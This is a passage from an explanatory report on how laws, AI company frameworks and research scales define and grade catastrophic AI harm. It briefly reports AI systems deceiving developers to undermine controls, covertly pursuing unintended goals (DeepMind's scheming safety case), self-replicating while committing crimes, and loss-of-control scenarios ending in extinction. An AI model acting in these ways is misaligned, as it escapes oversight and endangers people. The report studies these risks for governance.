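Assessors can still choose the metric in advance, but they have to forecast its value across a range of possible outcomes. Suppose a fault in an AI-controlled power grid has a 90% chance of causing ten deaths and a 10% chance of causing 10,000. The most likely toll is ten, the average is 1,009 and the worst case is 10,000. Assessors have to decide which of these to compare with the threshold, a choice that paleobiologists don't face when they study an extinction that has already happened.

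Researchers studying the present extinction don't know its final toll, just as AI assessors may not know the final toll of an ongoing incident. Hatfield and colleagues say the extinction's eventual size will depend heavily on how humanity responds. Marshall suggests calling it an "incipient" mass extinction, because the rate of loss is very high but the total is still small. His term distinguishes the harm already done from the harm that may follow, and AI assessors could make the same distinction during an incident. They could also track early signs that can be measured before the final toll is known, such as how many independent systems can still perform an essential job.

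### Why deaths differ from lost genera

A measure that suits genera may leave out what matters most about people, because a genus has no experiences and can't be wronged as a person can. A person's death is bad for that person and for those who loved them.

If an epidemic kills a million people and births restore the population within a decade, a measure of abundance recovers fully, even though the people who died haven't come back. Higher output or a better-run government may raise a score for social function, but it doesn't cancel those deaths either. The fossil measures can describe how much changed and for how long, but deciding how bad the change was, and whether a gain in one dimension can offset a loss in another, requires a moral argument.

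This applies most of all to human extinction. In a death toll, going from 99% to 100% of humanity adds one percentage point, while a species count doesn't change until the last person dies. Many writers on existential risk think this last step matters far more than a percentage point suggests, because it also rules out everyone who might have lived later. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes the philosopher Toby Ord's case for preventing extinction as resting on this lost future, and *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that people generally underestimate the full harm of extinction. How much weight future people deserve is disputed, and fossil evidence can't resolve the dispute. But a species count makes the boundary between near-extinction and extinction easier to see than a percentage of deaths does.

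### Metrics that people can game

Companies and governments can respond to a severity metric for AI harms by changing what they report or how they classify an incident, whereas species that went extinct could not change their behaviour to make the extinction look less severe.

This weakens the reassurance from Marshall's trilobite example, in which the errors largely cancelled out, because errors that benefit the person reporting them won't cancel. If 100 AI incidents each kill ten people and every report is wrong by three deaths, at random in either direction, the reported total will typically be off by about 30 from the true 1,000. If companies instead report three too few deaths for every incident, the total will be short by 300, and collecting more reports won't help.

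Extinction research also has interested parties. Steinhardt found neutral sources on recent extinctions hard to find because the numbers matter to arguments about conservation, and Erwin accused some proponents of a sixth mass extinction of trying to frighten people into action. The lesson about incomplete records therefore still applies to AI, but assessors also need to ask who produced each number and what they gain from it. Using several measures helps only if their data come from different sources, because a company that supplies all the data can distort every measure.

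## Where do laws, company policies and researchers draw the line for catastrophe?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models, and all three define a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's main safety policy sets the threshold at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars, and Meta's gives no figure. In research on global catastrophes, one common cut-off is 10 million deaths, which is 200,000 times the number in the state laws.

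Some of this variation is reasonable, because a legislature that wants companies to report incidents needs a lower threshold than a researcher who studies threats to civilisation. But the definitions also differ in what they count, how they group events and how much an AI model has to contribute to the harm, and these differences can matter more than the numerical threshold.

### The definitions in late 2026

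California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The other state definitions are in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three laws cover "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027.

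The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess "systemic risks" and report "serious incidents," and it defines both terms. Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations. Meta and Google DeepMind each have a single company policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* at Meta and the *Frontier Safety Framework* at Google DeepMind.

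| Text | Harm that counts | Time or incident rule | Causal test | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property" | "single incident" | "materially contribute" | Published safety framework, risk summaries for the state, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, with "more than fifty people" | "single incident" | "materially contribute" | Similar duties, but incident reports within 72 hours |
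| Illinois, SB 315 | The same, with "more than 50 people" | "single incident" | "materially contribute" | Similar duties, incident reports within 72 hours, yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| EU, systemic risk | No figure; significant effects on the EU market, health, safety, rights or society | Harm can spread "at scale" | Risk specific to "high-impact capabilities" | Risk assessment and a safety framework |
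| EU, serious incident | One death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | None | "directly or indirectly" | Initial report within 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "death or grave injury of thousands of people", or "hundreds of billions of dollars" in economic damage | "Instantaneous or irremediable" | "Net new": not possible with existing tools, such as those of 2021 | Safeguards before release, or during development for the most dangerous capabilities |
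| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "greater than 50 fatalities", or $1 billion in property losses | "single incident" | "materially contribute" | Tests before release, and no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", with no figure | Leaves out harm that happens regularly | A capability that raises the risk if nothing mitigates it | Capability assessment before external release |
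| Meta | "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects" | "Instantaneous or irremediable" | "substantially contribute" or "uniquely enable" | Safeguards before release, or before further development |

The state laws count a serious injury the same as a death. They also count property damage, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts economic damage of any kind. A cyberattack that destroyed $300 million of equipment and data and cost businesses $5 billion in lost sales might fall below the state threshold, because lost sales are not clearly property. New York's law also excludes falls in share prices.

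None of these definitions requires victims to die within a set period. If one release of a pathogen kills 10 people in the first week and 60 more over two years, all 70 deaths can still arise from a single incident.

### Where the numbers came from

New York's RAISE Act sets its casualty threshold at "more than fifty people", according to the final definition quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 had set it at 100 or more, which some accounts still give. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with text almost identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and the later amendment repealed the original wording.

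In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53 that covered "mass casualties" without giving a number. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency and incident reporting. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put their advice into law. An earlier draft of SB 53 had a threshold of more than 100 people, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.

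| Text | Year | People | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy | 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Replaced |
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Vetoed |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Repealed |
| California SB 53, earlier draft | 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Amended |
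| California SB 53, as enacted | 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In force |

The money threshold doubled between SB 1047 and the final SB 53. The casualty threshold fell by half, to 50, between the draft of SB 53 and the final law. The legislature doesn't explain the choice of 50 in the findings that open SB 53. The law requires a yearly review of which models and developers it should cover, but not of the casualty or dollar thresholds.

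Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard. Their agreement is weak evidence that 50 is the right number, because New York copied California, which did not explain its choice, and Illinois modelled its law on both.

The much higher figures in company policy date back at least to Anthropic's 2023 policy. OpenAI's current definition is close to Anthropic's original one but also counts grave injuries. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its original figures now matter mainly because others probably based theirs on them.

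### What happens when a risk or incident qualifies

The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on the stated scale, so the definition can apply before anyone is hurt. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send summaries of the risks from models it uses internally to the state, normally every three months.

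None of the three laws sets a level of risk at which a developer must hold back a model. Developers write that rule into their own frameworks, and the state can fine them for breaking it. In New York, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original bill would have allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

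The threshold for reporting an incident is lower than the 50-person definition suggests. Developers must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that leads to death or bodily injury
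- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A single injury qualifies if the developer has lost control of the model, and deception can qualify without any injury. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

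The laws are unclear about events that risked catastrophic harm but caused less harm than the threshold. Suppose an AI-assisted chemical attack could easily have killed 500 people but killed only 20 because the wind changed. A regulator could argue that a catastrophic risk materialised, while a developer could reply that the event was too small to count.

In the EU, the death of one person can make an event a serious incident. The Code of Practice gives developers two days to file an initial report after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days after a death, and 15 days after serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The shortest deadline is for infrastructure disruption, which counts under the state laws only if it also causes enough casualties or property damage.

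OpenAI uses its definition of severe harm to choose which capabilities to track, and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development. For example, a model reaches the High level in biology if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological or chemical threats.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model to reach the Preparedness Framework's Critical level in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI was still applying the framework then, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

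### When many small harms count as one

A single-incident rule is a clause that counts only harm from one event. Suppose an AI agent acting without human supervision tricks 300,000 people into sending it $5,000 each. The total is $1.5 billion, which exceeds the state threshold if the whole campaign counts as one incident. If each theft is a separate incident, the largest loss is $5,000, far below the threshold.

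None of the three state laws defines "incident". The developer usually files the report, so it is the first to judge whether the thefts count as one incident, and it has an incentive to count them separately. Members of the public can also submit reports, but they are unlikely to know about the other victims.

Other texts allow some harms to be added together across incidents. SB 1047 covered a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure as well as a single one. Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes includes large financial losses from scams and extortion carried out at scale. OpenAI is studying whether AI systems could survive and copy themselves while committing crimes that "collectively" amount to severe harm. The fraud in the example would fit Meta's definition well, though $1.5 billion is far below OpenAI's figure of hundreds of billions.

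OpenAI and Meta also exclude some slow harms. Each normally requires that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible measure can put it right. A gradual loss of jobs that retraining could partly repair would not qualify. Meta acknowledges that gradual or partly reversible harms can be catastrophic, but leaves them to other company processes.

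### How much must the model contribute?

Under the state laws, an incident also counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. California's statute requires the incident to combine one of these behaviours with harm on the stated scale, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the behaviours beside the casualty and dollar figures as if any one item were enough.

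This requirement excludes some very large harms. If a criminal closely supervises a model throughout a cyberattack that causes $5 billion in damage, the attack seems to fall outside all three categories. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack on critical infrastructure. The state laws also exclude risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so a military AI system could cause mass casualties without meeting the definition.

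The wording of the causal test also matters. Suppose two trained chemists use a model to help make a nerve agent, and their attack kills 80 people. The model cut the work from two years to six months, but the chemists could have finished without it.

Anthropic's 2023 policy covered harm that a model "directly caused" and that would not have happened otherwise. This attack would probably fail that test even if it killed enough people, because people made and released the weapon and could have done so without the model. Under the state laws, the model only has to "materially contribute", which it probably did. New York's original bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which the Future of Privacy Forum considers narrower than California's test. It would be hard to prove that one attack among millions of ordinary uses was a probable consequence.

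Meta's two tests lead to different duties. If releasing a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic attack, Meta rates it High and requires safeguards before release. Meta rates a model Critical if it would "uniquely enable" such an attack and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned deployment. The chemists' model meets only the weaker test, because they didn't need it.

A developer can also argue that the information was available elsewhere. The state laws accept this defence only if the public could find the information in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots), so a company can't use a competitor's model as an excuse. Similarly, OpenAI compares its models' help in biology with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't shift as newer models spread.

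This protection matters because some company policies lack it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that several measured risk relative to competitors. If every company accepts whatever its rivals have already released, standards can fall across the industry without any one company appearing to lower them.

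### Two definitions at OpenAI and none at DeepMind

OpenAI's two frameworks set very different thresholds for severe harm. An attack that killed 500 people would be above the threshold in the Frontier Governance Framework but below the one in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledges that the documents may define catastrophic risk differently. When OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

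OpenAI's legal definition also differs from the law it is meant to follow. California counts deaths and serious injuries, but OpenAI's definition mentions only "fatalities". A chemical release that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200 would far exceed California's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's. OpenAI presents its figures as examples of severe harm, so it could still treat the release as severe, but the statute would apply whether or not it did.

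The same flexible wording lets OpenAI include election interference and other harmful manipulation, even though these may not kill anyone or destroy property. But OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess these risks. Its risk tier for manipulation remains exploratory, unlike its tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

Meta defines catastrophe by describing outcomes instead of setting a numerical threshold. For loss of control, it doesn't describe the final harm, because many of the possible harms are hard to foresee. It counts losing its ability to evaluate a model before release, or to monitor one in operation, as a catastrophic outcome, on the assumption that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. This lets Meta act before anyone is hurt, but it gives outsiders no way to compare the severity of a monitoring failure with that of a chemical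 attack.

Google DeepMind did not define a precise threshold for severe harm, which caused difficulty for outside reviewers. In 2025, its researchers published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They argued that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause "severe harm" by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six reviewers found no definition of severe harm in the safety case. A related DeepMind paper described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", but left the threshold for society to decide.

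The reviewers answered that DeepMind had to state what scale of harm its argument covered, since society had not agreed on one. To continue, they defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They based this definition on New York's law and a British scale for security risks. A claim that a model can't cause severe harm is untestable until someone says how much harm is severe, though DeepMind had a fair point that a company shouldn't settle this question alone.

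Vague definitions are common in the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, partly because many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. The 12 include Anthropic, which had the highest overall score at 34%.

### Cut-offs in catastrophe research and national planning

Researchers who study global catastrophes use much higher thresholds. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković wrote that a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would count as a global catastrophe, while one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses would not. They deliberately left the definition vague between those points. Even 10,000 deaths, which they considered too few, is 200 times the state laws' casualty threshold.

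Other researchers use a share of the population, commonly the death of a tenth of humanity, which Steinhardt used in his forecast. That would now be more than 800 million people, or 80 times Bostrom and Ćirković's figure. Unlike their fixed number, this threshold rises with the world's population. Both thresholds are far below an existential catastrophe.

National risk assessments are closer to the state AI laws. The US Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011 set a separate cut-off for each type of event. An earthquake or flood qualified if it caused more than $100 million in direct losses, while a dam failure qualified if it killed one person. The government used these cut-offs only to choose which events to analyse, so an event could qualify without being a national catastrophe.

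The British scale that DeepMind's reviewers consulted comes from the National Protective Security Authority, which advises on threats such as terrorism. Its "severe" level covers 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds in economic damage from a single incident. The scale has several levels, and the next one begins above 1,000 deaths. The reviewers' main definition kept that upper limit even though it had only one level. Read literally, it would exclude an attack that killed 5,000 people, unless the injuries or economic damage qualified. Their appendix avoids this problem by using "greater than 100".

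### The case for a low, countable threshold

SB 53 does not explicitly justify its casualty figure, but it shows why its drafters wanted definitions that outsiders can check. The legislature found voluntary reporting by AI companies too inconsistent and called for reporting that is "standardized, and objective". Its instructions for reviewing which developers the law covers favour definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. A casualty count and a sum of money meet those aims better than a word such as "devastating".

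Specific thresholds also help courts. If a state sues a company for failing to report an attack, lawyers can use hospital records and repair bills to argue about whether the harm passed the threshold. That would be much harder if the law covered only "severe" harm. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, but what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Vague company thresholds add to that uncertainty.

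A low threshold also allows earlier action. The legislature wanted prompt reports so that the government could respond to emerging risks. Smaller disasters are more common, so a threshold of 50 people should give regulators more cases to learn from than a threshold of thousands. The lower threshold also covers risks that a company could ignore if it planned only for the worst outcomes.

OpenAI justifies its high threshold by arguing that the most severe risks should receive attention in proportion to their size. A company that gave every billion-dollar cyberattack the same priority as a possible pandemic could spread its safety staff too thinly. OpenAI also says its safeguards address many harms below the threshold.

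These arguments support different thresholds for different duties. Filing a report is a small burden for a developer, so a reporting threshold can be low even if some reported incidents turn out to be minor. Halting development is far more burdensome, so a higher threshold is easier to justify, provided the company can recognise the danger before the harm occurs.

None of the three state laws defines "serious injury", so a court that has counted 51 victims would still have to decide whether every injury was serious. It would also have to decide whether all the injuries came from one incident and whether the model materially contributed to them.

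## How do AI risk studies grade severity on a scale?

Each state law sets a single threshold for what counts as catastrophic. Researchers who compare many kinds of AI harm more often use a severity scale, which gives example harms at each level, so that they can grade a data leak and an epidemic on the same scale.

Saeri and colleagues used a five-level scale in their survey of AI experts. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* grades past incidents. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a scale that developers and regulators can use to assess one AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research scored published scenarios in which people lose control of AI.

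| Scale | What it grades | Levels | Kinds of harm | Treatment of several harms at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Kinds of risk, over five years | 5 | 10 | The highest level counts |
| MIT | Single past incidents | 5 | 13 | Each kind of harm gets its own level |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Possible scenarios for one AI system | 6 | Deaths, dollars, lost jobs and several unquantified harms | The highest risk level counts |
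| Stix and colleagues | Scenarios in the literature | Score of 0–100, split into three categories | Economic cost | One dollar total |

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran in September, October and November 2025. For each of the 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They rated only risks they knew about, so the number of experts rating each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that are hard to interpret.

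The experts considered two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed no new safeguards aimed at AI, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumed that organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe with mitigation |
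|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or cyber-offence | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race to release AI systems) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing one by 2030. With mitigation, five risks stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed at 5% or higher. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

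Readers can't combine these percentages into the chance of at least one catastrophe. The researchers didn't ask for a combined probability, and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated. If the risks were independent, 18 of them at 10% each would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. The categories also overlap, since a biological weapon designed with AI could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

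The ranking by mean severity is less useful than the chances of catastrophe, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. False information made the top five with a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, but AI misalignment, in which a system acts against human goals, did not, even though its chance was about 17%.

This can happen because the mean treats the five levels as equally spaced. Suppose one risk is certain to cause level 3 harm (1 to 99 casualties). Another has an even chance of causing negligible harm (level 1) or more than a million deaths (level 5). Both have a mean severity of 3, although the first kills at most 99 people and the second kills more than 500,000 on average.

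### Does the same level mean the same amount of harm?

The experts worked from a table of example harms, published online by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. Here are some examples for the top three levels.

| Kind of harm | Level 3, substantial | Level 4, severe | Level 5, catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1–99 casualties | Up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths |
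| Financial | $1 million–$100 million | $100 million–$10 billion | $100 billion or more |
| Environmental | Species become endangered | Species go extinct | Global ecological collapse |
| Democratic | Systematic voter suppression | Authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |
| Privacy | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Breach affecting more than 1 million people | Total surveillance state |

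Harms at the same level can be very unequal. A leak of two million people's personal data is at level 4, and so is an epidemic that kills 900,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that authoritarian lock-in, meaning a dictatorship that nobody can remove, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million listed beside it in the table.

Even the two columns with numbers are inconsistent with each other. Dividing each level's financial threshold by its casualty threshold gives an implied exchange rate in dollars per person. Level 3 starts at one casualty or $1 million, and level 4 at 100 casualties or $100 million, so both imply $1 million per person. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies only $100,000 per person. At the lower levels' rate, a financial loss would have to reach $1 trillion to count as catastrophic.

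The financial and property damage columns also have a gap. Level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no level. Level 5 originally started at $10 billion, but the researchers raised the threshold because people who tested the survey thought it was too low, and because some existing risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They decided that adding a sixth level would make the survey too demanding, but they could have closed the gap by extending level 4 to $100 billion.

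The gap could have affected real answers. The researchers asked how likely each level of harm was over five years but didn't specify whether to add up separate losses. One expert doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. A $20 billion loss in one year falls in the gap, but five such years total $100 billion, enough for a catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference point for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the example harms could move individual risks across it. Sampling error could also do this. False information is among the top five risks, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so even it might belong below 10%. The experts clearly saw a serious chance of catastrophe from many AI risks, but the count of 18 could easily change.

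When a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied. This avoids adding deaths to lost privacy. However, an outcome that reaches level 4 for six kinds of harm gets a lower grade than one that reaches level 5 for one kind and causes no other harm. Adding another kind of harm to the table can raise a risk's grade but never lower it.

A harm is hard to grade when the table has no column for it. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, and the table had no column for harm to them. Saeri and colleagues told the experts to adapt the column on human rights, but many found this difficult. The researchers then left the risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings to mean it was unimportant.

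### Grading incidents one at a time

The *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and grade each incident from negligible to catastrophic, separately for each of 13 kinds of harm. The first ten kinds come from a taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, whose work Saeri and colleagues also adapted. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

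Separate grades let readers see that an incident did little financial damage but serious psychological harm. But readers can easily mistake the grades for totals. A voice-cloning scam may appear under both financial and psychological harm, so adding the columns would count it twice. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind. If 50 of 1,000 incidents injured someone, at least 950 would be graded negligible for physical harm, but that count wouldn't measure how serious the injuries were in the 50.

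People submit reports to the database voluntarily, so it isn't a representative sample of AI incidents. MIT reports that the language model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. That is encouraging, but the model and the experts could still make the same mistakes. MIT advises treating any trends as only indicative.

A larger problem is that the tracker, like the state laws, considers each incident separately. MIT acknowledges that this leaves out diffuse harms, such as jobs lost to AI.

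Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found a related problem when they tested rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. The rules used MIT's harm categories and normally required a severity of at least level 4. Two of the ten test cases involved many small harms. In one, users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. In the other, OpenAI estimated that roughly 500,000 people a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT.

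Neither case reached level 4 for any single kind of harm, although regulators treated the harm as severe. Gomez and colleagues explain that distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity don't match the harms described on existing scales. Both cases scored level 3 in several categories, and there was no rule for combining those scores.

They report that both cases then passed the severity test once they grouped the small harms together, and elsewhere they put the deepfakes at level 4 or 5 in aggregate. That is hard to reconcile with the level 3 scores unless the assessors relied on their own judgement where the written descriptions fell short. Ten cases are too few to show how often scales fail in this way, but they show that it can happen with prominent incidents.

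MIT's category for psychological harm fills part of the gap, but assessors still need a way to combine many harms, and they can't just add the grades. On Saeri and colleagues' scale, an incident with five deaths and an incident with 90 are both at level 3. Three incidents with 90 deaths each total 270 deaths, which belongs at level 4, while three with five deaths each total 15, which is still level 3. Assessors therefore need to record the number of people affected as well as the grade.

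Severity scales may also need to record who was harmed. Gomez and colleagues point out that a chatbot that encourages delusions is more dangerous to someone who already has psychosis, and that a sexual deepfake of a child is a different crime from one of an adult. Existing scales don't adjust severity for how vulnerable the victims are.

The Delphi scale has no column for psychological harm, which may have affected the results. Overreliance on AI, a category that includes emotional dependence, ranked 20th of 24 risks by severity. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, it ranked eighth. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have cared about harms that the scale doesn't fully capture, though people may also worry more about risks outside their own field.

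### Levels built from a number sequence

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted a method engineers use to estimate how chains of failures could cause an accident at a nuclear plant or on a spacecraft. An assessor writes scenarios in which an AI system causes harm, gives each a severity and a likelihood level, and looks up the pair in a table to get a risk level from 0 to 9.

The upper limits of the severity levels come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The rule starts at the eighth number, 21, and multiplies by the next number in the sequence at each level:

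upper limit of level n = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7), rounded

| Level | Calculation | Upper limit before rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 21 | 21 |
| 2, tragic | 21 × 34 | 714 |
| 3, severe | 714 × 55 | 39,270 |
| 4, devastating | 39,270 × 89 | 3,495,030 |
| 5, extreme | 3,495,030 × 144 | 503,284,320 |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 503,284,320 × 233 | 117,265,246,560 |

Wisakanto and colleagues' example harms for each level fit these limits if one unit stands for one death or $1 million. A scam that steals about $20 million is level 1, a manipulation campaign with thousands of casualties is level 3, and an accident that costs $500 billion is level 4. The rule fails for deaths at level 6, where the upper limit is 117 billion, about 14 times the number of people alive. In practice, level 6 can only mean any death toll above roughly 500 million.

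An event that killed just over a million people would be at level 4 of 6 on this scale, but at the top of Saeri and colleagues' scale. The state laws' threshold of 50 people falls within level 2.

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that such steep growth reflects the way AI harms can cascade through society. But they also chose the starting point and the number of levels to get a practical range, so the rule isn't evidence about how AI harm spreads. A simpler rule, such as multiplying by 100 at each level, would have worked about as well. The widening steps make the scale least precise for the worst events. An epidemic that killed four million people and one that killed 400 million would both be level 5.

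The researchers defend wide bands by arguing that nobody can estimate unprecedented harms precisely. They also accept that the estimates will be partly subjective, that another team might not reproduce them exactly, and that the example harms could keep assessors from imagining very different ones.

Like the Delphi study, this method favours the highest value. If an assessor writes several scenarios for one aspect of an AI system, the summary shows the one with the highest risk level. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, they keep the highest estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues chose these rules so that averaging wouldn't hide the worst risks.

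The drawback is that a system with one scenario at risk level 7 gets the same headline result as a system with 20. A longer assessment will also tend to produce a higher result, because each extra scenario is another chance for an estimate to come out too high. The method reduces both problems by including a count of scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, and a code for how thorough the assessment was. Anyone comparing two AI systems should check the counts and the code before relying on the headline result.

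### One dollar figure on two axes

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out what researchers mean when they warn about losing control of AI. They found 40 detailed scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate their economic cost. Four of these ended in human extinction. The others were two pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

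The team plotted the 12 scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity was how many people a scenario affected and how badly, and persistence was how hard it would be to stop the harm once it had begun. Stix and colleagues used economic cost as a proxy for both, arguing that larger disasters cost more and that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more than shorter ones.

Stix and colleagues then used the same dollar estimate on both the severity and persistence axes, because the scenarios gave too little detail to estimate persistence separately. Every point therefore lies on a diagonal, and the second axis adds no information. They recognise that severity and persistence can differ but consider them roughly equivalent for these 12 scenarios.

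Events that cost the same can last for very different lengths of time. Suppose one AI system destroys $50 billion of data in a day and then shuts down, while another spreads between computers and does $1 billion of damage a year for 50 years because nobody can remove it. Both cost $50 billion, so they would share a point on the graph, although only the second is persistent. The evidence on blackouts and heatwaves shows that a longer event costs more than a shorter one of the same kind, but not that we can infer duration from cost when the events are very different.

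To fit losses of very different sizes on one graph, the team converted dollars into a score with a logarithm:

score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

| Loss | Score |
|---|---|
| $1 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 20 |
| $1 million | 41 |
| $1.4 billion | 62 |
| $30 billion (the smallest loss plotted) | 71 |
| $1 trillion | 81 |
| $55 trillion | 93 |
| $550 trillion (extinction) | 100 |

Each tenfold increase in the loss adds about 6.8 points. A logarithmic scale makes sense because the largest loss is about 18,000 times the smallest, but it makes enormous differences look small. For example, a disaster that causes a tenth of the loss from extinction scores 93.

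The scores also depend on where the scale starts. If zero stood for a loss of $1 million instead of $1, the $1.4 billion event would score 36 instead of 62, though the order of the scenarios wouldn't change. Stix and colleagues describe the units as arbitrary, so a score of 62 doesn't mean "62% as bad as extinction".

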